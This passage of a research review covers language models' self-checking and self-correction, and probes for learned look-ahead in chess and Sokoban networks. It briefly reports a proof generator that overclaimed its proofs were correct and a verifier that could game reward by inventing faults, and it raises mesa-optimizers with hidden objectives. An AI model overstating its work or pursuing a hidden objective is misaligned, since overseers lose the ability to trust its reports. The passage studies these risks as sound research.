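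Comparing answers in pairs avoids the problem, because the model has to choose one. On average, the models chose the first answer in each pair 56% of the time, so order had only a small effect. Each further round of comparisons generally helped less, probably because the remaining wrong answers were the ones the model misjudged.

A model that tends to give its own answers a score of 10 could be favouring them because they are its own, or it could be lenient towards any fluent answer. To tell which, researchers would have to compare these scores with those the model gives to equally good answers from other models. *The Future of Facts* cites earlier work in which models preferred stronger models' answers to their own, which is evidence against simple favouritism.

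### Gains that depended on the right answer

Early studies reported that models improved their answers by revising them. *Self-Refine* raised the score on one constrained writing task from 44.0 to 67.0, and papers on other methods from 2023 reported gains in reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that much of this improvement came from how researchers had designed the experiments.

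In two of the earlier methods, the software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising as soon as they matched, so a correct answer could not be changed to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with this stopping rule, then removed it so that the models' own output determined whether an answer was kept.

| Model and task | First answer | Revised, correct labels decide when to stop | Revised, no labels |
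|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The labels can produce large gains even if the model has no skill at self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random guess from the options it had not yet tried, two rounds would have raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as high as the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

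Without labels, revision lowers accuracy if the model spoils more right answers than it corrects wrong ones. Improving accuracy by revision is therefore hard for a model that is usually right. GPT-4's right answers in mathematics outnumbered its wrong ones by 21 to 1, so to improve, its chance of correcting a wrong answer had to be more than 21 times its chance of spoiling a right one. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in mathematics fell only from 91.5% to 90.0%, a net loss of three answers out of 200, but Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Rewording the request for feedback did not raise either model's accuracy.

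*Self-Refine*'s writing result had a different explanation. According to Huang and colleagues, its feedback prompt stated the requirements more fully than its first prompt did. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single attempt, and revising with *Self-Refine* lowered the score to 75.1.

These models are now several generations old, and later results are less uniformly negative. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tested six models, from 1.7 billion parameters up to Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ambiguous pronouns and questions that invite misconceptions, with up to five rounds of revision. When the models wrote their own answers, accuracy rose in the first one or two rounds, then levelled off or fell as they changed more right answers to wrong ones. When they chose from a list, accuracy rose slowly, and they rarely changed a wrong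 first choice. Self-revision can help, but many rounds of it are risky without an outside check.

### When a self-judgment is a useful confidence signal

A system can also use the self-judgment to decide whether to give an answer, without revising it. The self-judgment should then be compared with the probability the model originally gave its answer, which is available without a second run. Phalod compared the two in five models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which tests difficult reasoning and knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

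The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The first column of scores uses the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, and the second uses the sum.

| Model and questions | Average per token | Whole answer | Self-judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
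| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Self-judgment worked well for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge. When the system gave only the half of its answers with the highest self-judgments, 12% were wrong, compared with 15% when it used whole-answer probability. When it gave 80% of its answers, self-judgment did worse, with 27% wrong compared with 24%. On TruthfulQA, whole-answer probability was better at both levels. TinyLlama's self-judgments on that dataset were worse than chance, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Rewording the verification prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

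Qwen-7B chose its answers by average token probability and got only 60% of ARC-Challenge right, so some of its mistakes may have been easy to detect, much as *Self-Refine*'s weak first prompt left room for easy improvements. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B belongs to a family trained to write long reasoning traces, but the test read its verdict from a single token, which may have affected its result. Phalod also found that self-judgment sometimes ranked answers better while its scores became less accurate as probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of such answers are right.

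### Recalling a fact and recognising it

*The Future of Facts* reports that models often recognise facts they can't recall, even though the trivia results suggest that they can't usefully check facts. In its experiments, eight models trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, learned to tell the right cure from a wrong one before they could name it. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to name the cure much faster than the ability to recognise it.

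OpenAI's GPT 5.4 showed a similar difference for real events. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the correct final score 50% of the time. When asked whether a proposed score was correct, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If two people propose different scores and one is right, checking both would accept only the right one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve either ability.

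This does not contradict Song and colleagues, because the incorrect scores in this experiment came from the researchers rather than from GPT 5.4. A model has already assigned a high probability to the wrong answers it generates, so it may accept them much more often than supplied ones. If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers as accurately as supplied ones, and its answers to each question varied, filtering could raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. If it accepted its own wrong scores as readily as correct ones, filtering would not improve its accuracy. The experiment did not measure which of these cases is closer to the truth.

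When facts change, a model checking its own answers could also approve one that is out of date. After the researchers trained models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both as correct. Similarly, on weekly music charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

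### How accurate a model must be to learn from its own judgments

A model's judgments of its own answers can also be used to select training data, but this is only worthwhile if the model is accurate enough. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth. Each model solved the puzzles and judged its own solutions several times. The researchers discarded solutions on which the model's verdicts were too evenly split, then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted to those it had rejected.

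The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4-billion-parameter version improved from 31.0% to 40.7%. Training the larger model on correct labels instead raised its accuracy to 46.6%. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model needs an initial accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles. But this threshold rests mainly on comparing these two models, so it could lie anywhere between 8% and 31%, or the results could reflect some other difference between the models.

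As with a separate verifier, the same error rates do more harm when right answers are rare. If both models accepted 90% of their right solutions and 50% of their wrong ones, 13% of the solutions the smaller model accepted would be right, compared with 45% for the larger model.

Further rounds of training add less. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% after a second round and 44.1% after a third. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models such gains as an exponential approach to a limit.

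### Failing to act on correct feedback

Revision can fail even when the criticism is right. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated this problem by replacing the model's own criticism with feedback from a rule-based checker. If a text had to be exactly 100 words long and the draft had 112, the feedback included both numbers and an instruction to cut 12 words. Other tasks required certain words in certain places or limited the length of each sentence. Each of 19 models could revise its draft up to eight times.

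Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Size alone did not explain the differences. On the tasks with an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 79.4% of the time and Qwen3 32B only 30.0%. Llama also did far better than three other models of 8 to 14 billion parameters when all four started from the same drafts, so its lead did not come from writing better first drafts.

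Some models barely responded to the feedback. When the feedback to Qwen3 30B-A3B called for anything from 10 fewer words to 20 more, the typical change in length was zero. In 85% of the failed runs on exact length, the model returned a draft identical to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier conversation made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to leave such a loop at the next step, but raised its final success rate in those runs by only 11 points, to 22%.

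These tasks have simple rules, and revising a proof in response to criticism is harder than deleting 12 words. But for constraints like these, the best models of 2026 can act on almost any correct criticism, so when they fail to correct themselves, the more likely cause is that they misjudged their own answer. When weaker models fail, the cause could be either the judgment or the revision.

### Measuring a self-check before relying on it

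Self-checking is most promising for multi-step problems that the model can work through again, such as mathematics and logic puzzles. It is least promising when a model must judge its own recall of a fact or is prone to the misconception it is checking for. Models of around 1 billion parameters or fewer have mostly gained little. Useful gains start at about 4 to 7 billion parameters on some tasks, but only at about 70 billion on Sudoku. Size is an unreliable guide, as the difference between Qwen-7B and the DeepSeek model shows, so it makes sense to test the particular model on the intended task.

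The test needs a few hundred questions with known answers. The model answers each one several times and judges every answer without seeing the correct one. The answers must be its own, because it may find errors from another source easier to reject. Suppose it accepts 180 of 200 right answers and 100 of 200 wrong ones. Its acceptance rates are then 90% and 50%, as in the first example, and the 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. If 20% of its answers are normally right, the gap is between about 0.08 and 0.14. The true margin is somewhat wider, because several answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

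It is better to choose the threshold on one half of the questions and measure the gap on the other half. Song and colleagues found that the best threshold was similar for most models on the same task, but they warn against using it on a different task. If the system will revise its answers, the test should count how many right answers it makes wrong and how many wrong answers it corrects when it has no correct labels to tell it when to stop. Giving the model accurate criticism in a separate trial shows whether it can use good feedback.

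A self-check must also beat other uses of the same computation. Generating ten answers and judging each one takes 20 calls to the model, so it should be compared with a majority vote among about 20 answers, adjusted for any difference in length between judgments and answers. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.0%, using nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

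## Training a model to check as it reasons, and testing whether the checks matter

The self-checks described so far rely on whatever ability to judge answers a model already has. Developers can also train a model to check its work as it writes. They can reward only correct final answers, which reinforces checking when it helps, or they can reward accurate judgments directly. Both methods produce reasoning traces with sentences such as "let me verify this", but the final answer may not depend on those sentences.

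### Rewarding only the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known example. The researchers trained a base model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran code against tests. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

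The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and each output received a score called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right and score 1 point each, and the rest score 0. The right outputs each have an advantage of 1.73, and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right outputs more likely, including the tokens of any check, whether or not the check helped. Useful checks should become more common faster because they appear more often in right answers, but a check that does nothing can also become more common.

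Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The researchers also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. However, the ten words include "but" and "however", which often have nothing to do with checking. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. This might mean that the model learned a new strategy, but the researchers doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, and both output length and accuracy jumped at that point.

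In the report's most famous example, the model interrupts its work on an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again with the same step as before, squaring both sides. The printed excerpt ends before the result, so it shows that the model learned to restart but not whether restarting helped.

### Why some base models learn to check

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that a model already shows occasionally in successful attempts. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after identical training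 Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

Even before this training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing attempts more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on example traces of them written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at about 30–35%, so longer output alone does not explain the improvement. Examples with these habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama seems to have needed the general pattern of trying, checking and starting again, which reinforcement learning could then improve.

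A model can also learn these habits from ordinary text. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages that contained many examples of them, rewritten as questions with reasoning and answers. After reinforcement learning, it did about as well as Qwen, whereas training on pages with few examples helped little. These results come from two small models and a game in which trying combinations and checking them is the obvious method, so the habits may matter less in other tasks.

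### Rewarding accurate judgments

Developers can also train the check itself. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) taught small Llama models to write a marker when they should abandon a Countdown attempt. The 1-billion-parameter model improved by about 40% over one that was trained on worked solutions and wrote its most likely answer. It kept a considerable advantage even when it could not go back, so second attempts do not explain the whole gain. The paper suggests that the marker also acts as a judgment of the current attempt, which would make it a kind of verifier.

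In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for correctly judging its own answers. The model answered each mathematics question several times, and a program labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known solution. The model then judged some of its answers and received a reward when its judgment matched the label. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so approving every answer would be correct only half the time.

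The researchers compared this with ordinary training on correct answers, using three Qwen2.5 models. The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained on answers | Accuracy, trained on judgments | Tokens, trained on answers | Tokens, trained on judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
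| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained on judgments, with no reward for solving problems, solved about as many problems on average as models rewarded for solving them, and wrote less. But some differences on individual problem sets were large. Training on judgments gave the 7-billion-parameter model 74.7% instead of 70.9% on one set, but 11.7% instead of 18.1% on AIME 2025.

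Training on answers changed the models' accuracy in judging a different model's solutions by between −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points, while training on judgments raised it by 5.0 to 16.7 points. Alternating between the two rewards gave the 7-billion-parameter model its best average, 40.3%, but took extra computation.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter traces to better-timed checks. The traces could also be shorter because training on judgments does not encourage long solutions, so length alone does not show that the checks are better timed.

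### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding proofs and honest assessments

A proof has no final number that a program can compare with a known answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore trains a language model, the verifier, to score each proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor faults and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored the first set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs.

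The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the fault. The team trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real. The second checker's average rating of the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier still scored proofs as accurately as before.

The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Without special training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. The team therefore rewarded both parts:

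reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the quality of its assessment. The table shows the reward when m is 1.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A correct proof always receives more reward than a failed one, but a failed proof receives more reward if the generator admits the failure than if it claims success. If the generator can only rate its proof 0 or 1, it does best to claim success only when the proof is more likely right than wrong.

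A stronger generator makes subtler mistakes, so the team kept retraining the verifier. In the last two rounds, software replaced the human markers. It ran the verifier many times on each new proof and accepted a reported fault only if most runs of the second checker confirmed it.

The finished model can revise a proof until it gives the proof full marks. Allowing up to eight attempts improved its proofs for 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, although the team's own verifier marked them. In results marked by human experts, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The competition runs began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof, so it is unclear how much of the success came from better checking and how much from the large search.

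### Counting how often a check changes the answer

The final answer in a reasoning trace may come from the first attempt, even if the trace contains many checks. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every proposed answer in each trace, then compared each answer with the next.

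More than 90% of the passages between answers left the answer unchanged, and for most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also proposed answers more often on easier problems, where they had less need to check.

Training improved first answers much more than it improved corrections. In one 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the first answer by 7.7 points and the gain from later text by only 0.1. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained small models on reasoning traces cut off at different points, from the first proposed answer to the sixth. Models trained on the longest traces were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, almost entirely because their first answers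 were better.

Adding more examples of successful corrections did not help either. Models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4–6% of the time, whether all or none of their training traces contained a successful correction. Training on written checks may therefore teach a model to solve problems better without teaching it to correct its answers.

However, this method counts only checks that come after a complete answer. If a model notices and fixes a wrong sign halfway through a calculation, Kang and colleagues would count the correction as part of the first attempt. Better checking may therefore account for some of the improvement in first answers.

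### Cutting the trace after the first answer

Cutting a reasoning trace short shows what the model would have answered without the later text. Kang and colleagues trained a small network to detect the first proposed answer, then made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning there. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the output became 30% shorter.

When accuracy dropped by 3.8 points, wrong answers rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, so the later text had prevented about a fifth of the errors the model made without it. The true share may be lower, because the detector could have stopped some traces before the model had finished its first attempt.

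Where a trace is cut determines whether the cut removes corrections or only confirmations. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) looks for the earliest part of a trace that contains the model's final answer. Suppose a trace proposes 40, corrects it to 42 and then checks 42 twice. Kang and colleagues' method cuts after 40, which removes the correction. Cutting after the first appearance of 42 would remove only the two checks that confirm it. This second method can show that a model went on writing after it had settled on an answer, but not whether earlier checks were useful.

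### Deleting checks and inserting errors

Researchers can also remove a single check and see whether the answer changes, but this can be misleading when the check confirms a right answer. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 = 408 and confirms it by dividing 408 by 24. If researchers remove the division, the model will probably still answer 408, even though the same check would have caught a mistake. Altering the check is more informative, because if the division now gives a number other than 17, a model that relies on the check should reconsider its answer.

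*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each step of a trace by its causal effect on the answer. Only a small share of the steps had much effect, and they were mixed in with many "decorative" steps that had very little. A sentence that announces a sudden insight can therefore be decorative. Models trained on traces containing only the effective steps reasoned more briefly without losing performance. The scores are approximate and may miss some of a step's effects. For example, if either of two steps would be enough to reach the answer, removing just one of them changes nothing.

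Some checks are repetitive, which is easy to mistake for care. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, an online essay, summarises a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues that compared traces from 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud. The models often rechecked claims they had already verified.

Researchers can test whether a model catches mistakes by inserting them into a partial solution and having the model finish it. In the example above, they would change 408 to 418. Chen and colleagues ran this test on 1,545 problems, using GPT-4.1 to add mistakes to partial solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model trained on judgments reached the right answer much more often than the original model, while the one trained on answers did only slightly better.

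This is good evidence that training on judgments produces checks that work. But a model may find GPT-4.1's mistakes easier to spot than its own, and it could also succeed by ignoring the partial solution and starting again.

### Finding the faulty step

To repair an error, a model has to find where it went wrong. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called Thought-ICS, in which a model writes one reasoning step at a time. If a check rejects the answer, the model looks for the first faulty step. Software removes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. The researchers tested eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

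When correct labels identified the wrong answers, Thought-ICS improved on ordinary written reasoning by 20–40%. Some of this improvement came from writing the reasoning in separate steps, before any correction. The labels also prevented right answers from being revised, as they did in the early studies that Huang and colleagues criticised.

Better evidence comes from comparing where the model restarted. The model was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when it restarted before the first error as when the error stayed in the text. With separate steps, models restarted early enough in about 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% for ordinary traces. Part of the effect could arise because easier problems have clearer errors and second attempts at them are also more likely to succeed. The location of the first error was also uncertain, because three other models identified it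 and they agreed exactly only 51% of the time.

Without labels, the system did more harm than good. A single self-check flagged 68% of wrong answers but also 33% of right ones. Revision spoiled 10.9% of the initially right answers and corrected 6.2% of the wrong ones. At these rates, revision lowers accuracy whenever more than about 36% of first answers are right. Revising only when all nine of nine judgments rejected the answer reduced the two rates to 6.0% and 3.5%, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

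The overall effect became positive when the system kept a revised answer only if the model eventually approved it, and otherwise returned to the first answer. This version did better than *Self-Refine* for every model except the smallest Llama. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether the models correct themselves or benefit mainly from well-placed second attempts.

### Checks that confirm, checks that correct and text that only looks like checking

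A working check can confirm a right answer or lead the model to correct a wrong one, while text that only looks like checking leaves the answer unchanged either way. The two are therefore hard to tell apart when the model is usually right, because both leave right answers unchanged.

If 85% of a model's first answers are right, and its check approves all of these and catches 60% of the wrong ones, 91% of all answers will still be unchanged. Checking can therefore be useful even if, as Kang and colleagues found, over 90% of checks confirm the previous answer. The low rate at which wrong answers became right is stronger evidence of a problem, but it does not show whether the models missed their mistakes or noticed them and failed to fix them, since a model that replaces one wrong answer with another may have detected the first error.

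To separate these cases, researchers need to test the same check on both right and wrong answers. If it mostly rejects the wrong ones but accuracy does not improve, the problem is in the revision. If its verdict is accurate but reversing it does not change the final answer, the model is not using the check.

A model can also check its work without writing anything that looks like a check. Early in its Countdown training, Qwen wrote out checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one solution after another until it found one that worked. It still had to recognise the right solution in order to stop, but counting words such as "wait" and "verify" would not detect this.

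## Testing a network for hidden look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Some networks write no text, so researchers must examine their activations to find out whether they compare options. The question matters for the hypothesis of Hubinger and colleagues that training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective might differ from the training objective, and the difference might appear only in situations that training did not cover.

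Good play can't show that a network searches. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays at grandmaster level, but it might rely on many rules about how positions look, such as favouring a knight move that attacks two pieces. Games are still the clearest place to test for look-ahead, because an engine can work out the best continuation from a position. Researchers then know which future moves to look for and which squares those moves involve.

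### Future moves in Leela's activations

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the tree search that the engine normally uses. The network takes a position and gives every legal move a probability in one forward pass. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own activations in each of the 15 layers. The network learned to match the results of searches run with an earlier version of Leela, so it could have learned to predict those results without learning to look ahead.

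In one test puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the best first move no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original position but patched in one square's activations from the changed position. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, which is enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%.

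The second piece of evidence comes from attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that pass information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

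Another 78 heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Rook heads, for example, connect squares that a rook could move between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from moving information out of the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece would do from a square it has not yet reached, which is part of what a simulator does.

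A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

These results show that Leela represents a continuation, computes some of its consequences and uses this information to choose a move. But Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per position and did not test whether Leela compares several, so the results do not show that it generates or evaluates alternatives.

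### How the choice of positions limits the result

The researchers began with about 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500, or 2.5%. They dropped a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, because simple rules might be enough to solve it. They also dropped a puzzle if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, because there would be no reason to expect the correct continuation in its activations. The small network also had to give the opponent's expected reply at least 50%, because nobody could predict the third move well without an obvious reply.

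The probe's 92% accuracy therefore applies to hard puzzles that Leela solves and where the opponent's reply is easy to foresee. It does not measure how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game, where many positions need no calculation.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. In the remaining 17% of the chosen puzzles, the effects were weaker, and the single attention weight mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. Some of the components the researchers found may be specialised for sacrifices.

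### Longer lines and competing moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that had just moved, and barely visible when the fifth move was itself a capture on the square where the opponent had just landed. Patching the seventh move's destination had only a small effect, and a probe predicted that move only slightly better from this network than from a random one.

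The head in layer 12 that carried information back from the third move also carried it back from the fifth and, in some puzzles, the seventh. It responded to similar patterns of squares for each move, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism for different future moves instead of learning a separate rule for each.

Cruz also looked for competing candidates, using puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how play would continue after either. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met these conditions. Patching the square where B's third move would land often made Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. The continuation of each candidate therefore affects the choice between them.

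This result extends Jenner and colleagues' finding to alternative lines of play, but the evidence that Leela evaluates those alternatives is weaker. Leela's probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that weakens B will strengthen A, even if the network never compares the two lines before its final step. In puzzles where both lines fitted the pattern that the layer 12 head responds to, the head seemed to carry information within each line separately. The groups were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each in the results Cruz reports. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

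### Right moves that Leela finds and then drops

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move Leela would choose after each layer by removing the contributions of all later layers. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle or late layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

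The network still showed signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe for the third move was 79% accurate, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's destination still had an unusually large effect. In some forgotten puzzles, patching detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first one layer before the end. Zeroing the single attention weight in layer 12 stopped the move from ranking first in 29.9% of these, so look-ahead had helped it rank first.

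Leela has a second output, which predicts who will win. When the researchers used it to compare the position after the right move with the position after the move Leela preferred, it favoured the right move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. The network could therefore identify the better position when it received each one as a separate input, but it did not use these evaluations when it chose a move in a single forward pass. An outside loop can use them, and Leela's normal tree search solved forgotten puzzles when it had enough time.

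Sandmann and colleagues attribute the lost moves to a learned preference for safety. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. When the researchers changed the activations after layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

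This is good evidence that caution suppresses some correct moves, but the change may also have made Leela less cautious in general, which tends to help on puzzles. The modified network solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that the original Leela had not solved at any layer, so the change did more than restore moves the network had already found.

### A Sokoban network that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for this game called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers run three times before each move, and their activations carry over to the next move. Unlike MuZero, the network has no built-in simulator or search. It learns only from rewards, which include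 points for placing boxes and a small penalty for every step.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of this kind and gave it extra computation by showing it the same position several times before it moved. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without them, it failed some levels that it solved with them, and on those levels it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

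The network also sometimes gained time on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. Most of these circles came in the first five steps of a level. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles, so most of them probably served as extra time for computation.

Probes could decode the network's plan from its activations. One probe predicted which way a box would leave each square, and it was correct for at least 90% of moves 50 steps in advance. The decoded plans became longer and more accurate during the extra steps.

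More time could also help a network that improves a single plan without considering others. Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for the whole loop of generating and checking several candidate plans, full or partial. They found that the network had a plan and used it, but their probe for the value of each plan failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense.

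### Steering the agent onto a longer route

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say a DRC agent is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For every square, they trained one probe on the agent's activations to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another to predict which way a box would next leave it. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the activations held information about the future that was not easy to read from the position.

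To test whether the agent acted on its plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added a signal meaning "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction signal at the start of the long one. The agent had to fill in the rest of the long route itself. For comparison, they added random signals of similar strength.

| Layer changed | Agent walks the long route | With random signals | Agent pushes a box along the long route | With random signals |
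|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random signals varied widely between runs, but the difference is large enough to show that the plan affects the agent's moves. In the researchers' examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route.

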